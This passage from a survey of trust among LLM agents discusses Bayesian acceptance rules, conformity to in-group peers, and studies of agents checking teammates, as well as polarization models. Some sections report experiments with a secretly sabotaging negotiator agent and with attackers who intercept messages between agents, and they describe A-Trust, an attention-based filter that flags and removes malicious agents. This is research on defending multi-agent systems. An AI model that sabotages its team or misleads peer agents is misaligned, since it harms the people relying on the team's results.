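The discount for outsiders is larger than the bonus for insiders, and it is largest for the colours, which mean nothing. Swapping the colours gave nearly the same results. The bonus for the model's own family and the discount for humans are not statistically significant differences from 13.3. Training that rewards deference to people may protect human opinions from the discount, or the models may have assumed that unlabelled peers were human. The effect is weaker in the models than in people. In the 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues based theirs on, 32 per cent of people followed a wrong majority when it was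 unlabelled, 58 per cent when it came from their own group and 8 per cent when it came from the other group.

A model that ignored outsiders did better in these trials only because the majority was wrong in every one, not because it had checked the answer. Ignoring outsiders would make it less accurate whenever they were right, which these trials did not test.

The experimenters then added one peer who gave the right answer. In people, a single ally makes it much easier to resist a majority. For the models, an ally from the majority's own group made no difference. An outsider who contradicted a wrong majority of insiders raised conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent, while an insider who contradicted a majority of outsiders lowered it from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent. A correction from an outsider can therefore make a model more likely to conform to a wrong answer, which is a problem for teams that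 mix models from several vendors.

Most of this effect disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Conformity without labels fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, and the average effects of group membership were no longer significant. Small effects of the colours remained, at 8.0 per cent for insiders and 4.8 for outsiders. Labelling the peers as safety-aligned changed overall conformity, but the difference between groups remained. Agents that reason before each decision are probably less susceptible to these effects than agents that answer immediately to save time and money.

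### Personas

Developers often give agents personas so that a team will offer varied views. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) found that agents in joint problem-solving and persuasion tasks conformed more to others who shared their persona. This held across models, group sizes and numbers of rounds. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) raises the worry that persona agents may discount useful information from peers unlike themselves.

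Li and colleagues also found that other agents gave less credence to personas from historically advantaged groups, such as men and White people, and that these personas pressed their own opinions less. This bias in credence depends only on the sender, whereas affinity depends on the match between sender and receiver. When both have male personas, affinity increases the receiver's trust in the sender and the other bias reduces it, so a study that used only male receivers could find neither. Testing every combination of sender and receiver personas separates the two biases. Neither is justified here, because describing a character as a man or a woman in the prompt does not change what the underlying model knows.

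### When similarity is a reasonable cue

A receiver is sometimes right to prefer senders like itself. A teammate that shares R's goal has less to gain from misleading it, and one that does the same task is more likely to agree with R about what makes an answer useful. If C is new but belongs to R's team, that membership may be the only evidence R has about C.

R can use such evidence without favouritism by treating it as a starting estimate. Suppose that, in R's experience, teammates are right 90 per cent of the time and outsiders 70 per cent. R could start each teammate with nine imaginary right messages and one wrong, and each outsider with seven right and three wrong. A new teammate then scores 0.90 and a new outsider 0.70. If each then sends 40 messages, 32 of them right, the scores become 41/50 and 39/50, or 0.82 and 0.78. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04 and keeps shrinking as evidence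 comes in, whereas a fixed affinity bonus of 0.20 would stay the same.

The cue also has to carry information, which a colour that the experimenter assigns at random does not. Sharing a model family can even be a reason to trust a group of senders less, because they may make the same errors, as reviewers built on one model may. Soffer and colleagues observed that most of their models gave a bonus to their own family, which is the opposite of what the risk of shared errors justifies.

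An experiment could separate the reasonable use of similarity from favouritism by showing the receiver which of each sender's past messages were right. The experimenter would vary independently how often the sender was right, how often it agreed with the receiver, and whether it shared the receiver's label. The new message should be a factual report on something about which the receiver has no view, such as the reading of a gauge it cannot see. Past agreement can help a receiver interpret a disagreement with its own answer, but if it has no answer and has seen which past messages were right, agreement gives it no further evidence about the report. The receiver should then accept messages equally often from two senders with equally good long records, and any preference for the one that agreed with it more often is affinity.

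To test the label, the experimenter would tell some receivers truthfully that it was random, and others that one group had been more accurate. A receiver that uses the label as evidence should ignore it in the first case and favour the more accurate group in the second, even if that group is not its own. Its preference should also weaken as the individual records grow. A receiver biased towards its own group would keep preferring that group throughout. Half of the new messages should be true and half false, so that the experiment detects when the receiver rejects true messages from outsiders as well as when it accepts false ones from insiders.

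## How past dealings enter the decision to accept

To use a trust score on the next message, the receiver needs a rule. The simplest is to accept the message only if the sender's score meets a cut-off. Other rules adjust the receiver's belief by a calculated amount, combine several senders' answers, or accept only part of what a sender reports. Many LLM agents have no explicit rule, and the model decides given the sender's record.

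### Thresholds

Under a threshold rule, R accepts every message from a sender whose score is high enough and drops the rest. How high the threshold should be depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a true message gains g and acting on a false one loses l, both compared with ignoring the message. If the message is true with probability p, acting on it pays on average when p × g exceeds (1 − p) × l, so

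accept if p > l / (g + l)

If a needless trip by the firefighting robot has a utility of -1 and catching a fire early has a utility of 9, R should send the robot whenever the probability of a fire is above 0.1. If a message asks R to delete a file, and a wrong deletion does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, R should delete the file only when the probability that deletion is right is above 0.9. With a single threshold for both, R would either ignore real fires or delete files it should keep.

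The rule needs the probability that this particular message is true. The sender's score equals that probability only if R had no view of the claim beforehand. When a sender with a score of 0.75 reports something that R thinks unlikely, the chance that the report is wrong is more than one in four.

### Bayesian discounting

Bayes' rule combines R's earlier view of a claim with the sender's reliability. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a sender is right with probability r on yes-or-no questions, its assertion changes R's odds to

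new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

This is the belief update from Olsson's model, written in terms of odds. Suppose R gives a claim a probability of 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. A sender with a reliability of 0.75 triples the odds to 9 to 7, and R's belief rises to 9/16, or 0.56.

| Sender's reliability | Factor on the odds | R's belief (0.30 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.56 |
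| 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.13 |

R can then apply its threshold to the new belief instead of the score. If it needs a probability of at least 0.7 to act, it acts only on the report from the sender whose score is 0.9.

In the running example, A and B both have a beta score of 0.75, though A has sent ten messages and B only two. R should change its belief by the same amount whether a message comes from A or B, because the probability that the next message is right depends only on the average of the beta curve. R's greater uncertainty about B matters when R decides whether to look for more evidence.

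In the last row of the table, a newcomer whose first two messages were wrong has a beta score of 0.25, so R would treat its third message as evidence for the opposite. With so short a record, this result depends on the formula's starting assumption that every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If R instead assumes that no sender does worse than chance and that all reliabilities from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, the newcomer's average reliability after the same two errors is 0.63. Its third message then raises R's belief from 0.30 to 0.42 instead of lowering it to 0.13.

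The factor also depends on how many options a question has. If there are four options and a sender's errors fall evenly on the three wrong ones, the factor is 3r / (1 − r). A sender that is right only half the time then triples the odds on its answer, as much as a sender that is right 75% of the time does on a yes-or-no question.

### Several senders and a shared source

When senders err independently, R multiplies the odds once for each sender. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote in which each sender's weight is log(r / (1 − r)). Using the reliabilities themselves as weights can give a different answer. Suppose one sender with a reliability of 0.9 answers yes and three with a reliability of 0.6 answer no. With the reliabilities as weights, "no" wins by 1.8 to 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the factor for "yes" is 9 and the three factors for "no" multiply to 1.5³, or about 3.4, so if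 R started at even odds, "yes" is right with a probability of 0.73.

The multiplication gives the wrong probability when senders share a source. Suppose two senders with a reliability of 0.75 both assert the claim to which R initially gave a probability of 0.3. If they observed it separately, the odds rise ninefold and R should believe it with a probability of 0.79. If both are repeating the same sensor reading, the second message adds no evidence and R's belief should stay at 0.56, its value after the first message. If ten senders repeat that reading, a receiver that counts them as independent becomes more than 99.99 per cent certain, although the evidence still justifies only 56 per cent. Partial copying also makes a second message much weaker evidence. If the second sender copies the first half the time and otherwise observes for itself, R's belief should rise only to 0.64.

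If R stores each sender's result on every question, it can look for signs that two senders share a source. Two independent senders that are each right 75 per cent of the time will both be wrong on about 6 yes-or-no questions in 100, while two that always repeat the same source will both be wrong on about 25. Separate trust scores don't show this difference, because each sender scores 0.75 in both cases.

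### Accepting part of a message

One message can contain several claims, and R may trust the sender on only some of them. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) gives the example of a doctor who examines a patient's throat and says that the patient has an infection and that the jewel in the patient's necklace is not a diamond. A sensible patient believes the diagnosis and ignores the remark about the jewel.

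In Hunter's method, the patient decides how far to trust the doctor's report before revising any beliefs. There are four possible states of the world, because the patient may be sick or healthy and the diamond may be real or fake. The patient groups the states that it does not trust the doctor to tell apart, so the two sick states form one group and the two healthy states form another. When the doctor reports that the patient is sick and the diamond is fake, the patient widens the report to the whole group of sick states and revises its beliefs only with "sick". If it does not trust the doctor to tell any of the states apart, all four are in one group and the patient's beliefs stay the same.

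In Hunter's account, the patient goes on believing that the diamond is real. This requires the patient to rank states that contradict more of its old beliefs as less plausible. The ordering in the worked example is cruder, with the states that fit the old beliefs on one level and all other states on the next. Under that ordering, the patient would believe that it is sick and have no opinion on whether the diamond is real.

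Grouping states works for areas of expertise that don't match any single word in the agent's vocabulary. For example, a doctor may know about lung infections in factory workers but not in astronauts. Groups alone cannot settle a conflict between two senders that the receiver trusts on the same subject, so Hunter also defines degrees of trust. He represents them as a distance between states, which grows with the receiver's confidence that a sender can tell those states apart. His model doesn't cover how a receiver learns these groups or distances from experience, but scores kept separately for each kind of task could supply them.

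### Whether language models use a record

A developer can put a sender's record into a model's context and let the model weigh it. KAIROS varied how often a model's peers had agreed with it, while *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied how often the peers had been right.

Their diagnostic tests used two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters. The model saw five earlier questions with the answers of two peers, one of which was always right and the other always wrong. It then saw both peers' answers to a new question, in one version with their reasoning. Zhou and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning on questions where the reliable peer stayed reliable. At test time they also swapped the roles, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right, and in another test they made both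 peers wrong. For Qwen 2.5-3B on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Test | Peers' answers only | Peers' answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles as before | 73.0 | 86.5 |
| Roles swapped | 62.2 | 81.1 |
| Both peers wrong | 5.4 | 48.7 |

With the reasoning visible, the model lost only about 5 points after the swap. A model that relied on the record should have done very badly, so this one was choosing between the two answers mainly by their content. When both peers were wrong, it scored below the 64.9 per cent that the same model reached after training without peers. It had learned to pick one of the peers' answers, but not whom to believe or when to reject both.

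The results are limited evidence of how well a model can use a record. The published percentages for Math500 are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests that the test set had 37 questions and that the drop after the swap was two questions. The example history that Zhou and colleagues print does not show which of the peers' earlier answers were right. The model therefore has to solve the old questions itself before it can tell the good peer from the bad one, which is hard for a model of this size. And a model that could recognise the better argument did not need the record during training.

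#### Reading the record first

Epistemic Context Learning addresses this problem in two stages. The model first receives only the history and writes a profile of the peers. It then receives the profile, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history. Without any training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on Math500 from 56.7 to 67.6 per cent when peers gave their reasoning. Training with a reward for naming the more reliable peer in the first stage raised it to 100 per cent, compared with 86.5 for the trained one-stage version. The same reward in a one-stage prompt made the model worse, because it learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

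Zhou and colleagues then tested larger models, without training them, on questions answered by four peers. In the harder condition, one peer argued for the correct answer and the other three argued plausibly for wrong ones. The models first named the most reliable peer, then saw the peers' answers without the reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 90 to 100 per cent and GPT-5.2's from 92.5 to 97.5 per cent. The test had only 40 questions, so the larger gain amounts to four questions. With ordinary peers of mixed ability, the same method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent. Because the comparison was with models that saw no history, these results show that a record can help large models, but not that such models would ignore the record if they received it in a single prompt.

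The swap test on larger models shows how strongly the profile influenced them. Accuracies are percentages on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, again with three deceptive peers and no reasoning shown. The two Qwen models had extra training.

| Model | No history | Profile first | Profile first, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0 | 85.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
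| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4 | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 96.7 | 46.7 |

GPT-5-mini gained little from the profile and lost little in the swap, while Gemini 3 Flash gained 12 points from the profile and lost 50 in the swap, the largest loss of the five. This loss doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini 3 Flash trusted its peer too much. A peer with five right answers out of five has a beta score of 6/7, or 0.86, and Gemini 3 Flash alone was right on 85.6 per cent of these questions, so it had about as much reason to follow the peer as to follow its own answer. If it had followed the peer in half of the cases where the swap made that peer wrong, its accuracy would have been about 43 per cent.

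### Paying to check a teammate

How much an agent spends on checking also shows how much it trusts others. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this in a game where four agents need a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other three, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer. In each round it can pass, spend one of its four coins to see and solve a teammate's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, who keep their remaining coins. A wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the program eliminates an agent at random.

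Three of the agents ran the same language model and the fourth followed a script, so Chen could choose when it would be wrong. The agents carried a summary of earlier games into each new game. For comparison, Chen ran the same models without memory between games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks, teammate always right | Checks, one early failure | Coins, teammate always right | Coins, one early failure |
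|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.39 | 2.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.08 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.80 | 3.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.79 | 2.53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.44 | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 1.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent when the scripted teammate was always right. Chen interprets this as trust in a proven partner, but much of it seems to be trust in the team as a whole. The agents check the puzzles in order, and the scripted teammate's puzzle comes last. Without memory, GPT-5.1 made 2.8 checks per game, only about 0.2 of them (7 per cent) on that puzzle. Most of the checks it later dropped were therefore on the other agents, which were copies of itself.

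How an agent reacts to a failure is better evidence of how it treats a particular partner. After the scripted teammate failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48 per cent of its checks at that teammate's puzzle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3 to 28 per cent. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, much as they did without memory, so they also checked teammates that had made no error. Most models checked less over the following games, but still more than in teams whose scripted member had never failed.

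The timing of failures mattered as well. After failures in games 1 and 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the teammate that had failed. After failures in games 1 and 5, it aimed only 24 per cent there, no more than after a single failure. A beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would be almost the same for both records after 11 games, at 0.80 for the first and 0.79 for the second, which is slightly lower because its last failure is more recent. Chen suggests that agents carry their history as a short narrative, in which two failures in a row become "this teammate is unreliable". But for Claude Opus 4.6, two adjacent failures in the middle of the run produced less targeting than two separate ones, 27 against 37 per cent. These percentages are averages over all games in which the teammate was right, including games before the failures.

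Chen reports that models that form trust earn more, which holds for GPT-5.1 but not generally. GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed its checking, yet it earned more than either Claude model when the teammate was always right, because it made few checks from the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, checked 5.6 times per game in the runs with failures and seldom volunteered, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from rounds when nobody volunteered. For GPT-5.1, which volunteered about twice as often, wrong passwords caused 32 per cent of deaths. The balance between checking and acting depends on the game's penalties, and each result rests on five to ten runs, so the ranking of models may not carry over to other tasks.

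### Accurate scores without agreement

An agent can also have an accurate score and still act on it poorly. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five LLM agents negotiate 20 projects in succession. Each agent had private preferences and a minimum it would accept. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's own, within 15 rounds. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. Every project had at least one deal that met the minimums of all four honest agents, who could pass it without the saboteur's vote.

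After each game, the agents scored one another by one of three methods. In the first, the model counted cooperative and uncooperative acts, and a program turned the counts into a beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the second, the model applied a rubric of five measures, such as how often an agent's rejection had been decisive and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. In the third, the model chose its own criteria. Scores from the last two methods were combined across games in a moving average that gave the latest game 30 per cent of the weight. Only the scores carried over from one game to the next.

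The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game, honest agents in groups with two stubborn negotiators ranked the saboteur last in 82.5 to 100 per cent of cases. No method was best for both models, but the beta score was the most consistent. However, agreement did not rise significantly for any method or model when agents received only the scores and a general definition of trust.

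Sarker and colleagues then added instructions on how to interpret the scores and use them in proposals and votes. To separate better use from better scores, they also replayed the scores from the first runs to agents that had the instructions. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal for Grok, in groups with one stubborn negotiator:

| Scoring method | Scores only | Replayed scores with instructions | Instructions throughout |
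|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 35.5 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Rubric | 37.0 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| Model's own criteria | 45.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |

Without any scores, 45.5 per cent of games ended in a deal. With instructions, the figure was 49.0 per cent when every score was fixed at 0.5 and 55.5 per cent when the scores were random, so the instructions had most of their effect when the scores contained real information. Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust–agreement gap" for the agreement that agents lose by using their scores badly. The replay shows that this gap was at least 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points here. With two stubborn negotiators, the replay raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance. Instructions made no clear difference for Gemini, although its scores could be more accurate than Grok's.

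A deal can survive only one rejection. The saboteur usually voted no, so a second no from an honest agent defeated the deal. In about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games with two stubborn negotiators, and up to 48 per cent of Grok's, this happened to a proposal that every honest agent could have accepted. The agents' private reasoning shows that the one casting the deciding vote usually knew who the saboteur was, but recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Some agents concluded the opposite, voting no because they expected the deal to fail anyway.

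Voting on a deal differs from accepting a factual report because the voter can work out from its own preferences what the deal is worth, whoever proposes it. The proposer's record doesn't change that value, but the records of all the agents help to predict the other votes. The agents nevertheless used trust to judge offers, accepting even those above their minimum 9 to 40 percentage points more often when they trusted the proposer. Rejecting such an offer from the saboteur can be self-defeating, because the proposal counts as the saboteur's vote in favour and three votes from honest agents would then force the saboteur into a deal. Holding out makes sense only if the voter expects a better offer before the rounds run out.

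### Combining the message with the record

A record describes only the sender, so R should also use any evidence in the message itself. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, a filter that judges messages by how a language model processes them. As a model reads, components called attention heads give each earlier word a weight that determines how much it influences the next step. A-Trust passes every message through Llama 3.1-8B, an open model whose internal weights a program can read, and records how much attention each head pays to the message.

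He and colleagues collected more than 20,000 messages, most of which violated exactly one of six standards: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, lack of bias, clarity and language quality. For each standard they trained a simple statistical classifier to recognise violations from the pattern of attention. The system blocks a message if any of the six scores exceeds its threshold. When the factual score is in an uncertain range, another model checks the claim with a web search.

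The classifiers separated good from bad messages much better than GPT-4o did when asked to rate them. He and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between a model's internal signals and its stated judgments. The comparison can't establish that, because the classifiers used attention from Llama while the ratings came from GPT-4o, and only the classifiers were trained on the dataset.

In tests with teams of Llama agents, A-Trust flagged about 77 to 90 per cent of malicious messages. It also flagged 7 to 10 per cent of messages in games that the team solved correctly without an attack. When an attacker intercepted messages between four fully connected agents answering physics questions, A-Trust cut the attack's success rate from 94.6 to 23.5 per cent.

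The system also records each agent's flagged messages and removes an agent if more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 queries were flagged for breaking a standard. This caught every malicious agent and no honest one, and in the same physics test it reduced the attack's success to 1.4 per cent. The high threshold protects honest agents from occasional false alarms, but an agent that sends bad messages only half the time would almost never be removed. The record contains only the filter's own verdicts, not judged outcomes. If the filter repeatedly mistakes an honest agent's clumsy style for a violation, those errors accumulate in the record and can get the agent removed.

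R could instead treat a flag as one more factor in Bayes' rule, next to a trust score based on outcomes. Suppose a filter flags 80 per cent of false messages and 8 per cent of true ones. A flag then multiplies the odds by 0.08/0.80, or 0.1, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.92/0.20, or 4.6. Starting from a belief of 0.3:

| Sender's reliability | Belief if the filter flags the message | Belief if it does not |
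|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

R would reject a flagged message even from the good sender, and would consider an unflagged message from the newcomer C although C has no record. The rates in this example are close to those He and colleagues measured on deliberate attacks. A filter may catch far fewer honest mistakes, especially those of a careful sender that writes well, and an unflagged message would then deserve much less credit.

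## How trust updating divides a population

When every agent in a group both sends and receives messages, how agents score one another affects what they later state. Suppose R raises its trust in senders that agree with it. It then accepts more of their messages and its beliefs move towards theirs, so they agree more often and R trusts them still more. R also loses trust in senders that disagree with it and learns less from them, so the disagreement lasts. If every agent does this, the group can split into camps that trust only their own members. Some groups in von Sydow's simulations of belief-based updating split this way, and other models help to explain when such splits form and last.

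### Distrust among honest agents

In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall model agents who all seek the truth and honestly share their test results with everyone. They had in mind the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors disagree about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help the patients and can read the same studies, but each discounts the other's evidence.

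The agents choose between two methods. They all know that the established method succeeds half the time. The new method is slightly better, but the agents know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each agent starts with a randomly assigned estimate of the probability that the new method is better. In every round, agents whose estimate is at least 0.5 try the new method a fixed number of times, and everyone sees the results. The others use the established method, which produces no evidence about the new one.

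When agents trust all results fully, the group always ends in agreement, usually on the better method. O'Connor and Weatherall then let each agent doubt results from agents with different beliefs. If d is the distance between two agents' probabilities, the receiver's confidence that the reported results are real is

confidence = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − prior probability of those results)

The multiplier m sets how fast the receiver's confidence in a report falls with the distance d between its belief and the sender's. Once m × d reaches 1, the receiver's confidence equals the probability it gave the reported results before the report, so the report has no effect. With m = 2, for example, an agent ignores any agent whose belief is 0.5 or more away from its own. At shorter distances, the receiver averages the belief it would hold if the results were real and the belief it would hold if they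 were not, weighted by its confidence that they are real.

In the worked example, two agents start at 0.6 and 0.3. The first tries the new method ten times, sees seven successes and moves to 0.88. With full trust in the first agent's results, the second would move to 0.68, but it reaches only 0.45, which fits m = 2. Both agents have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second agent will discount the first's next results more heavily.

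If the second agent starts at 0.2 instead, the same results raise its confidence only to 0.27. The gap between the two agents is now 0.61, and the second agent ignores the first agent's reports for as long as the first agent stays confident. It also won't try the new method, because it thinks the method is worse. With full trust, it would have reached 0.56 and started its own tests.

Across all the settings tested, 50 per cent of runs ended in a stable division, 40 per cent in agreement on the truth and 10 per cent in agreement on the wrong answer. These shares depend on the choice of settings, and a run counted as divided even if only one agent disagreed, so the trends are more informative. Stronger distrust led to more divisions and left more agents with the false belief, while a larger advantage for the new method made divisions rarer. In a second version, agents treated reports from distant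 agents as evidence for the opposite, and both division and false belief became somewhat more common.

A group divides permanently only if agents stop listening to one another altogether. At m = 1, agents discount one another but almost never to zero, and every group eventually agreed, though it took two or three times as long as with full trust. A developer could prevent permanent splits in this model by giving every sender a small minimum weight, as Littlestone and Warmuth did for senders whose reliability changes, but a temporary split could still last a very long time.

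### Unrelated questions and fixed labels

In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) extended their model to agents with beliefs about several unrelated questions. With two questions, each agent is a point on a square, with one belief on each axis, and the distance between two agents is the straight-line distance between their points. Two agents that agree completely on one question but are certain of opposite answers to the other are a distance of 1 apart. If m is 1 or more, they ignore each other's evidence even on the question where they agree.

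Agents formed camps in which the two beliefs went together more often than if agents had learned about each question separately. Very strong distrust could produce four camps, one for each combination of beliefs. True beliefs became rarer as distrust grew, except that mild distrust made them slightly more common, probably because slower learning kept the group from settling too early on a wrong answer.

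In another version, half the agents are certain of one answer to the first question, the other half are certain of the opposite, and none changes its mind. The first belief then works as a fixed group label, such as the vendor that built an agent. When the agents divided over the second question, they tended to split by label, although the label was unrelated to the question, and chance decided which group held the true belief.

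### Learning opinions and distrust together

In both models, trust depends only on how far apart two agents' current beliefs are. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, an October 2026 preprint by Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, each agent instead stores an estimate of every other agent and updates it with each message. The agents discuss yes-or-no issues, and their only evidence is one another's opinions, so no opinion in the simulation is right or wrong.

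Each issue is a list of 30 numbers, like the lists language models use to represent sentences. An agent multiplies each number by its own weight for that number, adds up the products, and answers yes if the total is positive. The agent also stores a distrust value for every other agent, which is positive if it expects that agent's statements to mislead and negative if it expects them to inform. It also stores how uncertain it is about its weights and distrust values.

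At each step the program picks an issue, a sender and a receiver at random, and the sender states its opinion. The receiver R has two probabilities to work with. One, a, is its probability that the message is true, judged by its own weights. The other, q, is its probability that the sender has stated the opposite of the truth. As in Olsson's model, the probability of hearing this message is

Z = a × (1 − q) + (1 − a) × q

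Z is small when a trusted sender contradicts R or a distrusted one agrees with it. R then changes both its opinion and its distrust in the direction that would have made the message less surprising. Apart from a factor for R's stored uncertainty, the changes are

change in opinion towards the message = (1 − 2q) × g(a) / Z

change in distrust of the sender = (1 − 2a) × g(q) / Z

Here g is the height of the bell curve at the point that corresponds to the probability. g is largest when the probability is 0.5 and falls to zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so R changes firm estimates less than weak ones.

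| Message | a | q | Change in opinion | Change in distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sender agrees with a firm opinion | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| Mildly trusted sender contradicts a firm opinion | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.21 | +0.82 |
| Firmly trusted sender contradicts a weak opinion | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.82 | +0.21 |
| Firmly distrusted sender agrees with a weak opinion | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.82 | −0.21 |

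R's distrust of a sender falls when they agree and rises when they disagree. When a trusted sender contradicts R, R mostly revises its opinion of the issue or of the sender, whichever it is less sure of. If R rates a sender as more likely to mislead than to inform, 1 − 2q is negative and R shifts toward the opposite of the message. In the last row, R moves away from its own opinion because a distrusted sender shares it.

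Caticha and colleagues derive the rule as the best one for a single student learning from a single, imperfect teacher. In a group, however, the sender may have got its opinion from R, or from others R has already heard. In the main simulations, each sender also addresses each receiver about 100 times on each of five issues, and R treats every repetition as a new report. This double counting, which a more careful receiver would avoid, may produce some of the certainty that divides these groups.

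### A check against a language model

Caticha and colleagues tested the two formulas separately on one language model, gpt-5.6-luna, set to low reasoning effort. In the opinion test, the model answered invented questions, such as which of two canal locks opened earlier, from six fictional records. The prompt also described an analyst who had been right on 0, 4, 10, 16 or 20 of 20 earlier questions. The researchers then added contrary records until the model reversed its answer, once with the analyst silent and once after the analyst had stated a conclusion. The difference in the number of records needed measured how far the statement had moved the model.

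Of 550 changes in opinion, 94.7 per cent were in the predicted direction. In two fifths of the cases the analyst had been wrong at least 16 times out of 20, so the model's opinion must usually have moved away from what the analyst said, which is reasonable when a question has only two possible answers.

In the trust test, the model first gave its opinion on a mild topic, such as whether a good education has to be difficult. It then read between two and five earlier statements by another agent and estimated the chance that this agent's judgement was sound. It repeated the estimate after a new message that agreed or disagreed with its own opinion. Of 712 changes in trust, 86.0 per cent were in the predicted direction.

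This result supports the general direction more than the particular formula, because any rule under which agreement raises trust would predict much the same signs. The sizes of the changes also fitted fairly well, with correlations of 0.90 for opinion and 0.85 for trust. The trust test matters more for the loop, because the model revised its view of the other agent without learning whether that agent had ever been right. But the experimenters never joined the two updates in one continuing exchange, so they did not observe the loop itself in a language model.

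### Four collective states

For the main simulations, Caticha and colleagues returned to their simplified learners and put 100 of them in each population. Every agent carries one of two labels, which have nothing to do with the issues. A biased agent overestimates its agreement with messages from its own group and underestimates it for the other group. At a bias strength of 0.5, an undecided agent that should give a message a probability of 0.50 treats it as 0.69 from an insider and 0.31 from an outsider. The experimenters varied this strength and the share of biased agents, and found four outcomes:

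| Bias | Result |
|---|---|
| None, or very few biased agents | Two opposed camps, unrelated to the labels |
| Towards insiders, in most agents | Both trust and opinions divide along the labels |
| Strong towards insiders, alongside many unbiased agents | Trust follows the labels, but opinions do not |
| Towards outsiders, in many agents | Distrust within each group, trust across groups, and no coherent camps |

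Trust updating can divide a population without any group bias. In eight runs with 400 unbiased agents, trust started at scattered values and ended near complete trust or complete distrust for most pairs. Chance differences at the start determined which camp each agent joined, except when bias towards insiders was widespread, in which case the irrelevant group label determined the camps.

A stronger bias did not always align opinions more closely with labels. When all agents had a bias of 0.5, the correlation between label and opinion was about 0.60. When half the agents had a bias of 1 and the rest had none, it was about 0.03, even after the simulation ran 2,000 times as long. The unbiased agents had formed opinion camps that included agents with different labels. A developer who measured one agent's bias in isolation could not tell which result to expect.

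Bias towards outsiders leaves the population unsettled because it can't divide into two camps whose members all trust one another. If three agents with the same label all distrust one another, any division into two camps puts at least two of them together.

It is unclear which of these states, if any, a population of LLM agents would reach, and Caticha and colleagues name testing this as the next step. In a further simulation, agents that overestimated their agreement with everyone reached consensus, and chat models may well behave more like those agents. Chuang and colleagues, whose work *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) reviews, found that networks of LLM agents drift towards consensus unless the experimenters induce confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits existing beliefs. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes LLM debates that converged because the agents leaned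 towards accepting some positions and rejecting others. Piao and colleagues, however, saw polarization in networks that thousands of LLM agents formed themselves.

 The debating agents were deliberately uniform and had no network of preferred partners, which may help to explain why the results differ.

### Early standing in repeated games

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied reputation among LLM agents playing the board game Avalon. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. A leader proposes a team for each mission, all players vote on it, and an evil team member can make the mission fail. Five agents, all running GPT-5.1, played 50 games in a row. The program assigned new roles at random for each game and revealed them at the end, and the agents carried notes about one another into later games.

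After 20 games, Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" in the notes. Alice had 76, Diana 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana joined approved teams 150 times, 46 per cent more than Bob and Eve, who joined 103 times. The difference was still 38 per cent without the cases in which leaders picked themselves.

This preference had little basis in the game, because a player's past roles give no information about its next one. Bob's standing may be partly due to luck in the early role draws. The notes described Bob as straightforward 27 times after games it played as good, and never after games it played as evil.

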